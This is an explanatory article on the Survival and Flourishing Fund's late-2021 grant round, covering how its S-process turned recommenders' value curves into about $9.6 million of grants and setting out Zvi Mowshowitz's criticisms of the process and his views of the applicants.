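# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's late-2021 grant round and Zvi Mowshowitz's account of it

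## How the round worked and who received the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects applications from charities, has a changing group of outsiders evaluate them, and passes the recommendations to wealthy donors. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because the donors keep the money until they choose to give it. Its stated aim is humanity's long-term survival and flourishing. Much of the money has gone to work on existential risks (events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects), above all AI safety. SFF started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research groups. BERI had received the money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn.

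In the second half of 2021, SFF ran a grant round that ended with recommendations of about $9.6 million for 17 organisations and projects. One of the six evaluators was the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, then best known for long posts on Covid-19. His account, *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, published on 14 December 2021, is still the best source on what the evaluators did, because SFF's own announcements give only an outline.

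Many of the applicants came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and has its own charities, conferences and grant-making funds. SFF has no formal tie to EA. Mowshowitz wrote that he is not an effective altruist and that the person who runs SFF does not consider himself one either. Still, many people are involved in both, and the list of grants reflects this.

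### The funders, the recommenders and the timetable

SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) set a deadline of 23 August 2021 and estimated that the round would distribute between $8 million and $12 million at the end of November. SFF welcomed late applications, but the evaluators did not have to read them.

The announcement named two funders, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described Tallinn as a co-creator of Skype in his blog post *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022). McCaleb is a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency ventures Ripple and Stellar. SFF's later *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) listed a third funder, the Casey and Family Foundation, but gave no information about it beyond the name. Tallinn was by far the largest funder, and he also chose the evaluators.

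SFF calls these evaluators recommenders. Tallinn listed people he thought would do the job well and asked whether they were willing. He then picked the final group using an element of chance and some rules of thumb, which favoured a spread of perspectives and a mix of new and returning members. Three of the six let SFF publish their names: Mowshowitz, Beth Barnes and Oliver Habryka. Barnes is an AI safety researcher who later founded the model-testing organisation METR. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which was itself an applicant. In the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he recalled that he "historically built the S-Process", SFF's method for turning opinions into grants. Andrew Critch, the mathematician who established SFF with Tallinn's support, co-developed the method.

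The other three recommenders stayed anonymous. SFF lets recommenders publish their own inputs if they protect the anonymity of colleagues who want it and respect applicants' privacy, which is why Mowshowitz could write so freely.

### From opinions to grants

The "S" stands for simulation. The software simulates delegation by calculating where the money would end up if the funders trusted one recommender with more of it and another with less. For this, it needs each recommender's view of every applicant as a curve rather than a yes or no.

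The recommenders began by declaring any ties to the applicants, and at their first meeting they voted on which ties counted as conflicts of interest. A recommender with a recognised conflict could answer factual questions about the applicant but had to stay out of the discussion and could not direct money to it. The group recused Mowshowitz from two applicants, Lightcone and the Median Foundation. He agreed that the Median Foundation recusal was necessary but was less sure about the Lightcone one, which he believed cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. In general, a recusal hurts an applicant less than one might expect, because the applicant needs only one keen recommender and the others can make up for the one who is recused.

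The first meeting also settled the schedule and who wanted to investigate which applicant. The recommenders talked through the goal as well, which was long-term survival and flourishing as the funders, mostly Tallinn, would understand it. Then everyone made a first pass through the applications and entered three numbers for each:

- the value of the first dollar the applicant receives;
- the last useful dollar, meaning the total beyond which more money would do no good;
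- the curvature of the line joining those two points.

Together the three numbers define a marginal value function, a curve giving the worth of one more dollar at every level of funding. With no curvature the value falls in a straight line, so that an applicant with half of its last useful dollar in hand gets half as much good out of the next dollar as it got out of the first. Curvature lets a recommender keep the value high until near the end and then drop it steeply, or the reverse. (Mowshowitz thought this scheme skewed some grants.)

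One entry on the list, "Hold", stood for returning money to the funders for future rounds. Recommenders gave it a curve, as they did for each applicant, so a dollar went to an organisation only if some recommender thought it would do more good there than if it were returned.

For the rest of the round the recommenders read, made enquiries, met some of the applicants and kept revising their curves. At the second meeting they voted on which discussions would be most valuable, helped by software that showed where their numbers differed most. An optional extra meeting followed in the same format. At the final meeting they concentrated on questions that could still change a grant, and their numbers became final when it ended. Mowshowitz counted four meetings of several hours each, on top of individual conversations and many hours of reading.

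According to SFF, the funders entered value functions "for deferring to each Recommender", much as the recommenders did for applicants. These determined how much money each recommender's opinions would direct. No recommender could count on a fixed budget, so their own value functions had to make sense at several budget sizes. The most heavily weighted recommender directed about twice as much money to applicants as the least heavily weighted one. Including money that was held rather than granted, the ratio was about three to one. The funders could also make final adjustments by hand and make grants that the process had not endorsed.

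Once the curves and budgets were set, the software went through the recommenders in turn, each time allocating $1,000 from that recommender's budget to the applicant their curves rated highest at that point. It repeated this until the budgets ran out.

SFF's 2021 announcement is too brief to check Mowshowitz's description against, but a later one gives more detail. SFF (2023) wrote that an algorithm works out the grants by "taking turns distributing funding recommendations from each Recommender in succession", with the marginal value functions setting the priorities. The recommenders then discuss the result, update their numbers and run the algorithm again, repeating this until the last meeting. The two descriptions agree on the main points, and Mowshowitz adds that each step is $1,000. Neither explains how the software schedules the turns when one recommender has twice as much money as another.

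### A worked example

The names and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are two applicants, X and Y, all the curves are straight lines, and each recommender judges the value of an applicant's next dollar by counting everything the applicant has received so far from anyone.

Recommender A has $300,000. A values the first dollar to X at 10 and puts X's last useful dollar at $400,000. For Y the figures are 5 and $200,000. If X already has *x* thousand dollars and Y has *y* thousand, then the next dollar is worth, to A,

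10 × (1 − *x*/400) at X, and 5 × (1 − *y*/200) at Y.

When A is the only recommender, the first $200,000 goes to X, which lowers the value of another dollar to X from 10 to 5, where Y starts. After that the two applicants share the money, and their values fall together. A's money runs out when X has $250,000 and Y has $50,000, and another dollar to either would then be worth 3.75.

Recommender B now joins the example with $150,000 and cares only about Y. B values the first dollar to Y at 10 and sees no value in funding Y beyond $200,000. B gives Y $1,000 on every turn while A is still funding X. By the time A might have started funding Y, B has given it enough that A sees little point in adding more. X finishes with $300,000 and Y with $150,000.

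| | Money available | X receives | Y receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $300,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| A and B | $450,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |

X gets $50,000 more even though B gave it nothing, because B's support for Y freed $50,000 that A would otherwise have spent on Y. This kind of thing happened constantly in the real round. Mowshowitz observed that when several people liked the same organisation, who paid for it often determined whose other favourites also got money.

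The alternation of turns is doing real work here. Had A spent the entire $300,000 before B began, X would have stopped at $250,000 and Y would have ended up with $200,000, the last of it worth nothing even to B. Taking turns keeps A from paying early for something B was about to cover. (In this example it makes no difference whether A and B alternate strictly or A moves twice for each move of B's.)

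The example can also include Hold, the option to return money to the funders. Suppose A values each returned dollar at a constant 3. If A allocates alone, A returns nothing, because even the last dollar granted is worth 3.75. If B also takes part, A stops giving to X at $280,000, where the value of another dollar to X falls to 3, and returns the remaining $20,000.

Funders can test their choice of weights in the same way. If they move $50,000 of budget from A to B, X drops to $250,000 and Y rises to $200,000. They can then ask whether B's judgement of Y justifies the change. This is the kind of counterfactual SFF means by simulation.

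The algorithm never compares A's numbers with B's. If A multiplied every value by a hundred, nothing would change, because A's curves only rank A's own options. So the process doesn't add up or average the group's opinions. An applicant whom one recommender loves and five think worthless does better than an applicant whom all six rate slightly below hold. SFF says the system is meant to favour things "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that the list of grants does not represent the group's average view.

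A recommender who thought a grant was harmful could therefore do little except argue against it. According to SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), any recommender in the first half of 2021 could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but not the grant itself. The group for the second half of the year gave up that right.

### The grants

SFF published 19 grant entries for 17 recipients, because two funders split the grants to two of them. The table below combines those entries, and the money came from Tallinn unless the table lists another funder.

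| Recipient | Amount | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1,417,000 | Regranted money, mostly in small sums, to people and projects working on existential risk |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 | Researched how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale (s-risk), especially from conflict involving AI |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | $979,000 | Researched how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter |
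| Alpenglow Group | $885,000 | Advised the UK government on extreme risks; now the Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $880,000 ($500,000 from Casey) | Ran the forum LessWrong and built offices and other infrastructure for people working on existential risk |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $699,000 | Regranted money to projects that build up the EA movement |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $591,000 | Researched AI policy; formerly part of an Oxford institute |
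| Ought | $542,000 | Built tools that use language models to help with research and reasoning |
| New Science | $500,000 | Supported young life scientists outside the usual university path |
| BERI–CHAI Collaboration | $498,000 ($250,000 from McCaleb) | Gave practical support to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley |
| AI Objectives Institute | $485,000 | Studied how to align AI, markets and other institutions with human aims |
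| Topos Institute | $450,000 | Did mathematical research, largely in category theory, meant to make technology safer |
| AI Safety Camp | $130,000 | Put newcomers into teams to try AI safety research |
| Emergent Ventures India | $115,000 | Made small grants to individuals with ideas for India |
| European Biostasis Foundation | $103,000 | Worked on preserving people at low temperature after legal death |
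| Modeling Cooperation | $83,000 | Modelled competition between AI developers |
| Research on AI & International Relations | $34,000 | Studied AI and relations between states |

The listed grants total $9,609,000. Tallinn supplied $8,859,000, or 92%. The Casey and Family Foundation gave $500,000, all of it to Lightcone, and McCaleb gave $250,000, all of it to the BERI–CHAI Collaboration. McCaleb had given almost the same amount in the first half of the year, but spread it over seven recipients.

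The money was concentrated. The top five recipients took 56% of it, and the bottom five shared less than 5%.

SFF did not sort the grants by purpose, so any breakdown involves some judgement. Here is one, based on what each recipient mainly did:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused organisations and projects (nine recipients) | $4,031,000 | 42% |
| Regranting funds (Long-Term Future Fund, EA Infrastructure Fund) | $2,116,000 | 22% |
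| ALLFED | $979,000 | 10% |
| Alpenglow | $885,000 | 9% |
| Lightcone | $880,000 | 9% |
| Science and other projects (New Science, Emergent Ventures India, European Biostasis Foundation) | $718,000 | 7% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Topos is a mathematics institute, and excluding it lowers the AI share from 42% to 37%. Emergent Ventures India is arguably a third regranting fund. The largest uncertainty is how much of the money in other categories also supported AI safety. Much of what the Long-Term Future Fund receives goes on to AI safety researchers, and Lightcone and Alpenglow both did a good deal of AI-related work, so the share that supported AI safety in some form was probably well above 42%.

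Regranting also means that SFF's recommenders did not know where a fifth of the money would finally go. The Long-Term Future Fund specialises in early-stage projects. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants averaging $34,600, and at that size SFF's $1,417,000 would cover about 41 of them. (EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation, is now closing it and launching a Transformative AI Fund.)

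SFF's list also names the charity that legally received each grant, since several recipients had no charitable status. Four grants went through the Centre for Effective Altruism or its American arm, and a fifth through the Effective Altruism Foundation. These five grants total $4,810,000, almost exactly half of the round. The hosting arrangements give some idea of how closely the recipients were tied to effective altruism's institutions, but little idea of what the recipients believed or did.

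In the previous round, in the first half of 2021, SFF recommended a similar total, about $9.8 million, but to 27 recipients, so the average grant rose from roughly $360,000 to $565,000 within six months. ALLFED's grant rose from $175,000 to $979,000 and the Long-Term Future Fund's from $675,000 to $1,417,000, while Alpenglow's fell from just over $1 million to $885,000. It's hard to say how much of this reflects changes in the organisations. Habryka is the only person named as a recommender in both rounds, and because the process follows its most enthusiastic member, the grants will shift when the recommenders change.

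All these figures are recommended amounts, not confirmed payments. SFF said they covered "most of" the endorsed grants, and warned that some might fall through if they proved too difficult or slow for the funders to arrange, and that others might be added later. SFF's running list of grants still shows the same 19 entries for the round, with the same amounts, so neither change seems to have been recorded.

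## Mowshowitz's criticism of the process

Mowshowitz liked the people in the round but distrusted the system around them. He had many friends in effective altruism (EA), but he did not share its moral frameworks, and he wrote of "very large, very deep, very central disagreements" with the movement and its main organisations. He worried most about how EA forms its beliefs. He thought the movement was drifting towards rewarding insiders and whatever scored well on its own measures.

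Mowshowitz had "nothing but praise" for the other five recommenders, at least given the EA assumptions that most of them worked from. He wrote that everyone took the job seriously and tried to cooperate instead of manoeuvring. One of the five shared many of his concerns. The others listened, and sometimes changed a grant as a result, but he thought he had mostly failed to convey his central points.

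Mowshowitz added that he was comparing EA with what it would need to be to accomplish nearly impossible tasks, not with the popular alternatives. One reader doubted that this caveat would work, arguing that it is hard to think of something as "deeply, deeply wrong" and "horrifying" and also as unusually good, so the harsh words would outweigh the rest.

Mowshowitz replied that by "wrong" he meant mistaken, not evil, and that he had specific things within EA in mind. He said someone can think the NFL is exceptional and still think there is something deeply wrong with how it handles concussions. He had written "horrifying" to acknowledge people who already see EA that way, though he admitted that the pursuit of money and power did horrify him.

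This shows that his views are consistent, but the reader's complaint was mainly about what people would take away. Another exchange illustrates that problem better. A student who ran a college EA group asked what the deep disagreements were, and offered to think less of organised EA if given reason to. Mowshowitz mostly declined to say, because he wanted people to reason from the information in his account. The student answered that someone who knows few EAs outside student groups can't do that. The student also couldn't infer much from Mowshowitz's being worried, because some of the possible reasons, such as EA being demanding, wouldn't worry the student at all. A reader in that position has little to go on besides Mowshowitz's strong words.

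### What got applicants more money

His criticism of the S-process itself is much more specific. He listed ten things an organisation should do if it wants money from SFF, and stressed that he did not want organisations to do them. He published the list because secrecy about how the process works favours insiders.

The simplest piece of advice was to apply at all. Applying cost little and the grants were large. He knew of a group that applied with almost no hope and got nothing, and he still thought it had made a good bet. The other nine sort roughly by cause:

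| Cause | What helped an applicant |
|---|---|
| The shape of the curves | Asking for a lot of money; having a credible case for spending that much |
| The recommenders' lack of time | A clear story of impact in a familiar cause area; general signs of competence; ties to insiders, short of a conflict of interest |
| Filters that reward familiarity | Apparent commitment to the right causes; no obvious way to do harm; no associations that make people uncomfortable; no known lies |

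By default, each curve is a straight line, with the value of another dollar falling steadily to zero. Suppose a recommender stops giving when another dollar is worth half as much as the first, because some other use of the money then looks better. An applicant that could usefully spend up to $200,000 gets $100,000. If it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, perhaps by saying that it would then not need to raise money next year, it gets $200,000.

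In general, if the last useful dollar is *L*, the first dollar is worth *v*, and the recommender stops at a value of *h*, the grant is

*L* × (1 − *h*/*v*).

Doubling *L* always doubles the grant, and *L* is the number applicants can most easily influence. If the recommender becomes twice as excited, *v* doubles, but the $100,000 grant only rises to $150,000. Doubling *v* has a larger effect for applicants closer to the cut-off, and it matches the effect of doubling *L* when *v* is one and a half times *h*. The $100,000 example fits Mowshowitz's remark that the capacity to absorb money could easily matter far more than a recommender's enthusiasm.

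A straight line can also produce too large a grant. Suppose an organisation has excellent uses for $200,000 and none for more. If it claims $400,000 and the recommender stops at a quarter of the first dollar's value, it gets $300,000, a third of which it can't use well. The recommender could instead enter $200,000 and add enough curvature to give nearly all of it. Mowshowitz was uneasy about this, and called it a hack, and rather dishonest, to pick an extreme curve to hit a chosen sum. That seems right about someone who starts from the sum and works backwards, but if the organisation's needs do stop at $200,000, a steep curve describes them accurately. SFF was planning an update that would let recommenders enter any steadily falling curve.

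An organisation that justifies a large grant by saying it can spend the money is then under pressure to do so. If it banks the money, donors may get out of the habit of giving. Mowshowitz compared this to government departments that always spend exactly their budget. He thought this pressure pushed charities to grow beyond their needs and gave them little reason to close once their original job was done. The recommenders told a few recipients not to feel obliged to spend their grants soon, but he didn't know whether this would help.

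The recommenders didn't have time to look closely at every applicant, so they relied on impressions they already had. An applicant planning to write AI policy papers was easy to categorise, and tended to get a reaction like "that's something that does something, I guess". One vague sentence of doubt about a group's competence could badly hurt its chances. This favoured safe and ordinary successes, whereas Mowshowitz thought that most things worth doing would probably fail. People known to a recommender, or to a recommender's trusted friend, had an advantage, and were also more likely to have heard of SFF.

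The remaining filters screened out applicants who made somebody uneasy. Recommenders often reasoned that they might as well fund a cheap project that was very unlikely to do harm, even if it might not do much good. Ambitious projects with a visible risk met more resistance, and several applicants that someone initially wanted to fund got nothing after others called them harmful. The group debated whether scientific progress and economic growth are bad because they might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking). It agreed to treat progress as good, but to value it somewhat less because of that worry, unless a project would specifically speed up artificial general intelligence.

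Rumour also played a part in the process. Mowshowitz accepted that the group needed some way to keep out bad actors, but wrote that reacting to red flags and loud complaints "wasn't exactly a robust justice system". He had fewer reservations about penalising lying, and thought that a clear and material lie should count heavily against an applicant.

Apart from the arithmetic, all this is one participant's impression. Outsiders can't tell how much each item mattered without seeing the other recommenders' notes and the applications that failed.

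### The recommenders' temptations

The recommenders had incentives of their own, and they could steer the discussions or choose which facts to emphasise. Near the end, they could see roughly where the money would go and how much a small change in their numbers would shift it. They also had to decide whose values to apply, since Tallinn wanted their independent judgement but most of the money was his.

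The biggest temptation was to let other recommenders pay for applicants that several people liked. Suppose recommenders C and D have $100,000 each, and both want a charity called Z to get $100,000 before anything else. Each has a second choice that the other doesn't care about. If both are honest, they take turns, and each gives $50,000 to Z and $50,000 to their second choice. If C pretends not to think much of Z, C's second choice gets $100,000, while D pays for all of Z and has nothing left. If both pretend, Z gets nothing, even though it was their first choice.

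Habryka described this trick in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, and said that having the funders decide last helps partly because they can check for it. Mowshowitz likewise expected that a recommender who went rogue would lose influence over the money and not be invited back. These checks only work if a funder can distinguish a tactical low score from an honest one, which must often be hard. Mowshowitz wrote that he followed the spirit of the process as far as he could and believed that everyone else did too. It isn't possible to tell from the grants whether they did.

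An obvious response would be to pool everyone's scores, so that nobody gains by leaving a shared favourite to someone else. The difficulty is that the scores have no common unit, and they weren't even good estimates on each recommender's own scale. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates of impact would differ between applicants by orders of magnitude, yet nobody entered such numbers, and everyone produced something closer to a ranking. If SFF added the scores up anyway, the recommender who wrote the biggest numbers would have the most influence. (Habryka has since described a virtual "mean recommender", an average of everyone's implied values to which funders can choose to defer. Any such average needs some rule for putting the scores on one scale.)

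### One enthusiast is enough

The S-process is exposed to the unilateralist's curse because a single recommender can get an applicant funded. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, so the group takes harmful actions too often.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be, and what it costs to prevent it. Imagine a harmful applicant that each of six recommenders has a 10% chance of mistakenly wanting to fund, and an excellent but odd one that each has a 30% chance of appreciating. If the recommenders judge independently, the chances that these applicants get money are:

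| | One supporter is enough | Two supporters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful applicant | 47% | 11% |
| Excellent but odd applicant | 88% | 58% |

Real recommenders talk to each other, so their judgements aren't independent, and discussion was the main protection in this round. Mowshowitz thought society is far too quick to tell people what they can't do. But he felt the S-process went to the opposite extreme, because the outcome was almost the same whether the other five recommenders considered an applicant mediocre or terrible.

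The recommenders had two formal tools, an "ultimatum" for extreme cases and the veto on public endorsement. Mowshowitz did not explain the ultimatum's terms, but he believed that someone would have used it if one particular organisation had been about to get money, and possibly for one or two others. The veto goes back at least to SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to veto one of the grants, and two others if they had gone through, because people would have taken his silence for approval as long as he had the right to object. Other recommenders had noticed this problem, and the group voted unanimously to give up the veto so that the list could be complete without implying that all six agreed with it. This probably increased openness less than it sounds, because SFF had promised in the previous round that grants it made itself would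 eventually appear on its homepage even after a veto, though that may not have covered money that came directly from a funder. The change also removed the only public sign that somebody objected. For the next round, SFF (2022) marked disputed grants with an asterisk.

Mowshowitz suggested four repairs:

1. Let recommenders enter negative scores for applicants they consider harmful, and make these highly visible to the others.
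2. Let the others choose how to respond, and keep apart two reasons for lowering a score: being persuaded, and deferring to a colleague while still disagreeing.
3. Before dividing the money among the recommenders, fund the organisations that most of them would support if they controlled all of it.
4. Given the stakes, think about the problem more.

The proposal to fund shared favourites first is the most promising. It would solve the problem of C and D, because Z would get its money before either of them had a budget to protect. Someone would still have to settle how much each shared favourite gets, and a recommender could exaggerate that figure. Negative scores would work as warnings, but one person's −5 can't meaningfully be added to another person's 10, because the scores have no common unit. If SFF added them anyway, anyone could block a grant by entering a large enough negative number.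 Mowshowitz admitted that every mathematical solution he had devised had "horrible strategic incentive issues".

A defender of the process could reply that Mowshowitz was criticising it for doing what SFF intends, which is to favour whatever excites at least one recommender. One reader supported this aim, arguing that if humanity is currently losing, it should make higher-variance bets, as a team that is behind near the end of a match should try long shots. Most group decisions reduce variance, because the members veto or water down each other's unusual ideas.

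This argument works well for projects that will probably achieve nothing but might achieve a great deal. It is weaker for projects that could make matters worse, unless there is already little left to lose. And if Mowshowitz's account is accurate, the round didn't much resemble a search for long shots. He describes so much money being available that an applicant didn't need to excite anyone, only to convince one person that funding it was better than holding the money, while the filters worked against anything strange. Such a process keeps much of the risk that a lone recommender will make a mistake but loses some of the benefit of that person's vision.

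### Too little time and Too Much Money

Mowshowitz thought the trouble was how much there was to learn about so many organisations. He didn't think the meetings wasted much time. The recommenders looked into only some of the applicants, usually with one person spending a few hours on each. Some grants of six or seven figures had, in his words, "remarkably little" behind them. Earlier grants influenced later ones, so a mistake could spread. He couldn't have doubled his own hours, and he guessed most of the others couldn't have either.

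He took up a suggestion to have other people do preliminary work. If he served again, he would hire researchers to investigate every applicant before the recommenders started, and to look more closely at those in line for large grants. The researchers would also put the key facts into a consistent form, answer questions, and check the recommenders' notes and scores for mistakes. He thought the main danger was that evaluations would shift towards whatever the researchers could assess.

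Readers liked the idea, and one had hoped for a while that funds would try it. Finding the right people might be difficult, though. Mowshowitz said that assistants had almost never saved him more time than they took up, and one reader suspected that anyone good enough at such work could get a better-paid job. Habryka has proposed an easier change, which is to let recommenders specialise. In the podcast he called it "insane" that SFF wants every recommender to read every application. Specialising would save many hours, but it would leave fewer recommenders able to talk an enthusiast out of a bad grant.

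Besides the shortage of time, Mowshowitz described a problem he called "Too Much Money", a phrase he borrowed from the poker player Antonio Esfandiari, meaning that there was more to spend than there were good places to spend it. His evidence was that any of the six recommenders, if given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. The group almost managed to spend it all, but only by combining their lists. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, he still remembered 2021 as a time without many great opportunities.

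He blamed cryptocurrency for the surplus. People in and around EA had bought it early, and several of the largest donors had made their fortunes from it. He guessed that the organisations he would most have wanted to fund hadn't applied because they didn't need the money.

Mowshowitz's claim that EA had too much money applied only to donors who limited themselves to existing charities that fitted EA's usual categories. He thought it would be crazy to say that EA had too much money for everything it might do. To show that larger uses existed, he pointed out that a donor could in principle buy a whole company and run it for the public good, and that Twitter alone was worth about $33 billion.

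He feared that the surplus would also harm the recipients. An organisation with too much money no longer has to prove itself, and it attracts people who care mainly about money. Smaller donors lose interest because their gifts no longer matter. Other organisations may drift from their missions to chase similar grants.

However, the evidence about the six separate budgets is ambiguous. If recommenders knew about different good projects, each would return money when acting alone, but together they would spend it. The same would happen if they made different mistakes. Pooling their lists is the reason for having six people in the first case, but leads to the unilateralist's curse in the second. Telling the two cases apart would take the careful investigation that nobody had time for.

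One reader suggested that if EA expects to be much richer later and doubts that the present is an unusually decisive moment, it could treat "Hold" as a decision to invest, so that recommenders would feel less pressure to lower their standards. The same reader worried that rich institutions tend to become self-perpetuating and lose their purpose, and wanted someone to found an organisation for a single project of 6 to 18 months and promise to close it afterwards. The founders could use a good result to win support for their next project. Mowshowitz liked organisations that stop at the right time, but he warned that judging founders by known metrics would encourage them to aim at the metrics.

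### How much of the money went to EA

Mowshowitz wrote that the round was "largely captured by the EA ecosystem" and that most of the money went to organisations with explicit EA branding in their application titles. SFF did not publish those titles, but it did publish the names of the receiving charities. These are a reasonable substitute because he labelled applicants in his account by project and legal recipient, as in "Alpenglow@CEA", where CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism.

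| What counts as EA-branded | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own name includes "EA" | $699,000 | 7% |
| The receiving charity has "effective altruism" in its name | $4,810,000 | 50.1% |
| The same, plus Lightcone | $5,690,000 | 59% |

Mowshowitz counted Lightcone, so the claim holds comfortably by his definition. But Lightcone's money went through the Center for Applied Rationality, and neither organization has "effective altruism" in its name. Without Lightcone, the EA-branded grants exceed half of the total by only $5,500.

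Even that thin majority depends on which charities received grants on behalf of other organisations. The Centre for the Governance of AI received its $591,000 through the Centre for Effective Altruism, but it had received a small grant through BERI in the previous round. If it had used BERI again, the share would have been 44%. In the previous round, charities with "effective altruism" in their names received only about 17% of the money. One change of host can't explain an increase from 17% to 50%, so the later round probably did lean more towards EA's institutions.

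It is harder to say whether this amounts to capture. EA groups' share would rise if the recommenders gave them the benefit of the doubt, as Mowshowitz believed they did. It would also rise if EA groups made up most of the serious applicants, and his account suggests that they were the most likely to hear about SFF and to know how to apply. A list of rejected applications would help separate these explanations, but SFF's announcement names only the successful ones.

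## His verdicts on the applicants, and their replies

Mowshowitz was reluctant to judge applicants in public because other donors might copy his opinions instead of investigating for themselves, he was bound to get some things wrong, and arguments about who deserves large sums of money quickly turn political. He went ahead because staying silent would have wasted much of the recommenders' work. His account includes opinions on 13 of the 17 recipients on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, and on several applicants that got nothing.

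Mowshowitz found some applications easy to set aside because they had nothing to do with the long-term future. One group wanted to take children in Flint, Michigan, fly fishing, which he fully supported but didn't think this money should fund. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with better rules than the country around them, was harder to decide on. He hoped such cities would allow useful things that rich countries forbid, and his test case was the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Although his questions made it fairly obvious which answers he wanted, the institute's staff told him that this wasn't what they did, and he praised them for saying so.

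### AI safety

Mowshowitz considered AI safety by far the most important cause, but the applicants made him despair. He reasoned that somebody would probably already be funding an obviously good project, so an open call attracts weaker ones. The problem is also so hard, with so few signs of progress along the way, that researchers drift towards easier questions that produce papers.

He was excited about the Topos Institute, a late applicant. Its mathematicians didn't share his or Tallinn's view of the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he would have chosen different details. But they were capable and were working on the hard problems they thought mattered most. He regretted not giving Topos more, which he blamed on its modest request and the default curves.

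He called the BERI–CHAI Collaboration clearly worthwhile, without elaborating. He was more hesitant about the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its detailed plans were better than most, but he thought concern about s-risks was currently a bigger worry than s-risks themselves. He declined to argue for this claim, so it's hard to assess. The centre had a reasonable plan for limiting the harm such concern might do, and he came to think the work should go ahead.

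(Mowshowitz first abbreviated this centre as "CLTR", but those initials belong to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the former Alpenglow.)

In this area, he was harshest about some applicants he didn't name. Their papers treated AI safety as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect. In each round, two developers choose whether to press a button marked "safety", which requires them to give something up. The papers conclude that this can go badly and that perhaps somebody should regulate it. He read so many of these that his eyes glazed over. He conceded that officials might listen only after someone has written the same paper twenty times for twenty audiences, but he didn't expect much to come of it. He was no keener on projects that would put "AI safety" into more job descriptions without making AI safer.

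He withheld the names because he had read quickly and didn't want to start a rumour. That was fair to the applicants, but it gives donors little to act on. The four recipients he never discussed by name all worked on AI: the Centre for the Governance of AI, AI Safety Camp, Modeling Cooperation and Research on AI & International Relations. His complaint also covered applicants that got nothing, so he did not necessarily mean these four.

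### Science and innovation

Several applicants wanted to improve how people do science. To judge them, Mowshowitz used the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between shallow and deep patterns. He thought that GPT-3, then a leading language model, worked by memorising many shallow patterns, and that most people and institutions mostly do much the same. In his view, academic science has become good at producing papers and grant applications and worse at finding things out. So he asked whether each project would help people who were really thinking or people who were repeating shallow patterns.

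New Science met Mowshowitz's standard because he could believe that its staff would carry out their plan. He could not believe the same of SocialMinds, a project at Carnegie Mellon University. He also turned down PrivateARPA, but his notes on it had not been saved, and he worried that he had relied too much on other people's impressions and made a mistake. The European Biostasis Foundation appealed to him because it was testing which preservation techniques work. He also accepted its argument that people who expect to be revived might care more about the future. Even so, he felt he should have been able to find something better, and he funded it partly because the field was weak.

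Ought was the applicant Mowshowitz changed his mind about. At first he thought it was harmful, because it was using GPT-3 to speed up research and he expected this to speed up everything except the thinking, and so mostly help people who churn out papers. He was judging the language models of 2021, and the argument gets weaker as models get better at the thinking. The other recommenders were more positive, largely because they knew and trusted the people involved.

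The AI researcher Jessica Taylor later gave Mowshowitz a different picture of Ought. She described it as a test of Paul Christiano's idea that a big task can be broken into small ones, each of which a person could solve in, say, an hour. If an AI can do every small task safely, perhaps it can do the whole task safely too. Mowshowitz's instinct was that this approach is confused, but he knew that Christiano was excited by it. During the round he had already decided that Ought was probably worth more than nothing, so he had stopped trying to talk others out of funding it, though he gave it none of his own allocation. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to learn it was harmful after all.

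Partway through the round, Mowshowitz realised that he was allowed to recruit applicants. He wasn't excited about enough of the existing ones, so he brought in Emergent Ventures India, a programme of the economist Tyler Cowen. He thought Cowen was exceptionally good at spotting talented people and making them more ambitious. Mowshowitz also approached the economist Robin Hanson about prediction markets on whether companies should fire their chief executives, but nobody was available to run the project.

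### ALLFED and the probability of nuclear war

The recommenders received several proposals for preventing nuclear war, and Mowshowitz thought none would have any effect. One applicant, Strategic Risks, wanted to make a show named "Radioactive Road Tripping". The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) aimed instead to keep survivors from starving if smoke blocked the sun. Mowshowitz was impressed that it had noticed a huge problem that almost nobody was preparing for.

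Other recommenders doubted that ALLFED could grow, since much of its value might come from one person. Some felt that academics should now take over, which did not reassure Mowshowitz at all. He regretted that nobody had established whether its food technologies would work. There was also some support for a "hindsight grant", which would reward ALLFED for founding the field, regardless of what it did next.

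The most serious doubt was about honesty. According to Mowshowitz, ALLFED had averaged a range of estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war and then used that average for every future year. This is wrong because each peaceful year is evidence for the lower estimates. Someone had pointed out the error, and ALLFED had not fixed it.

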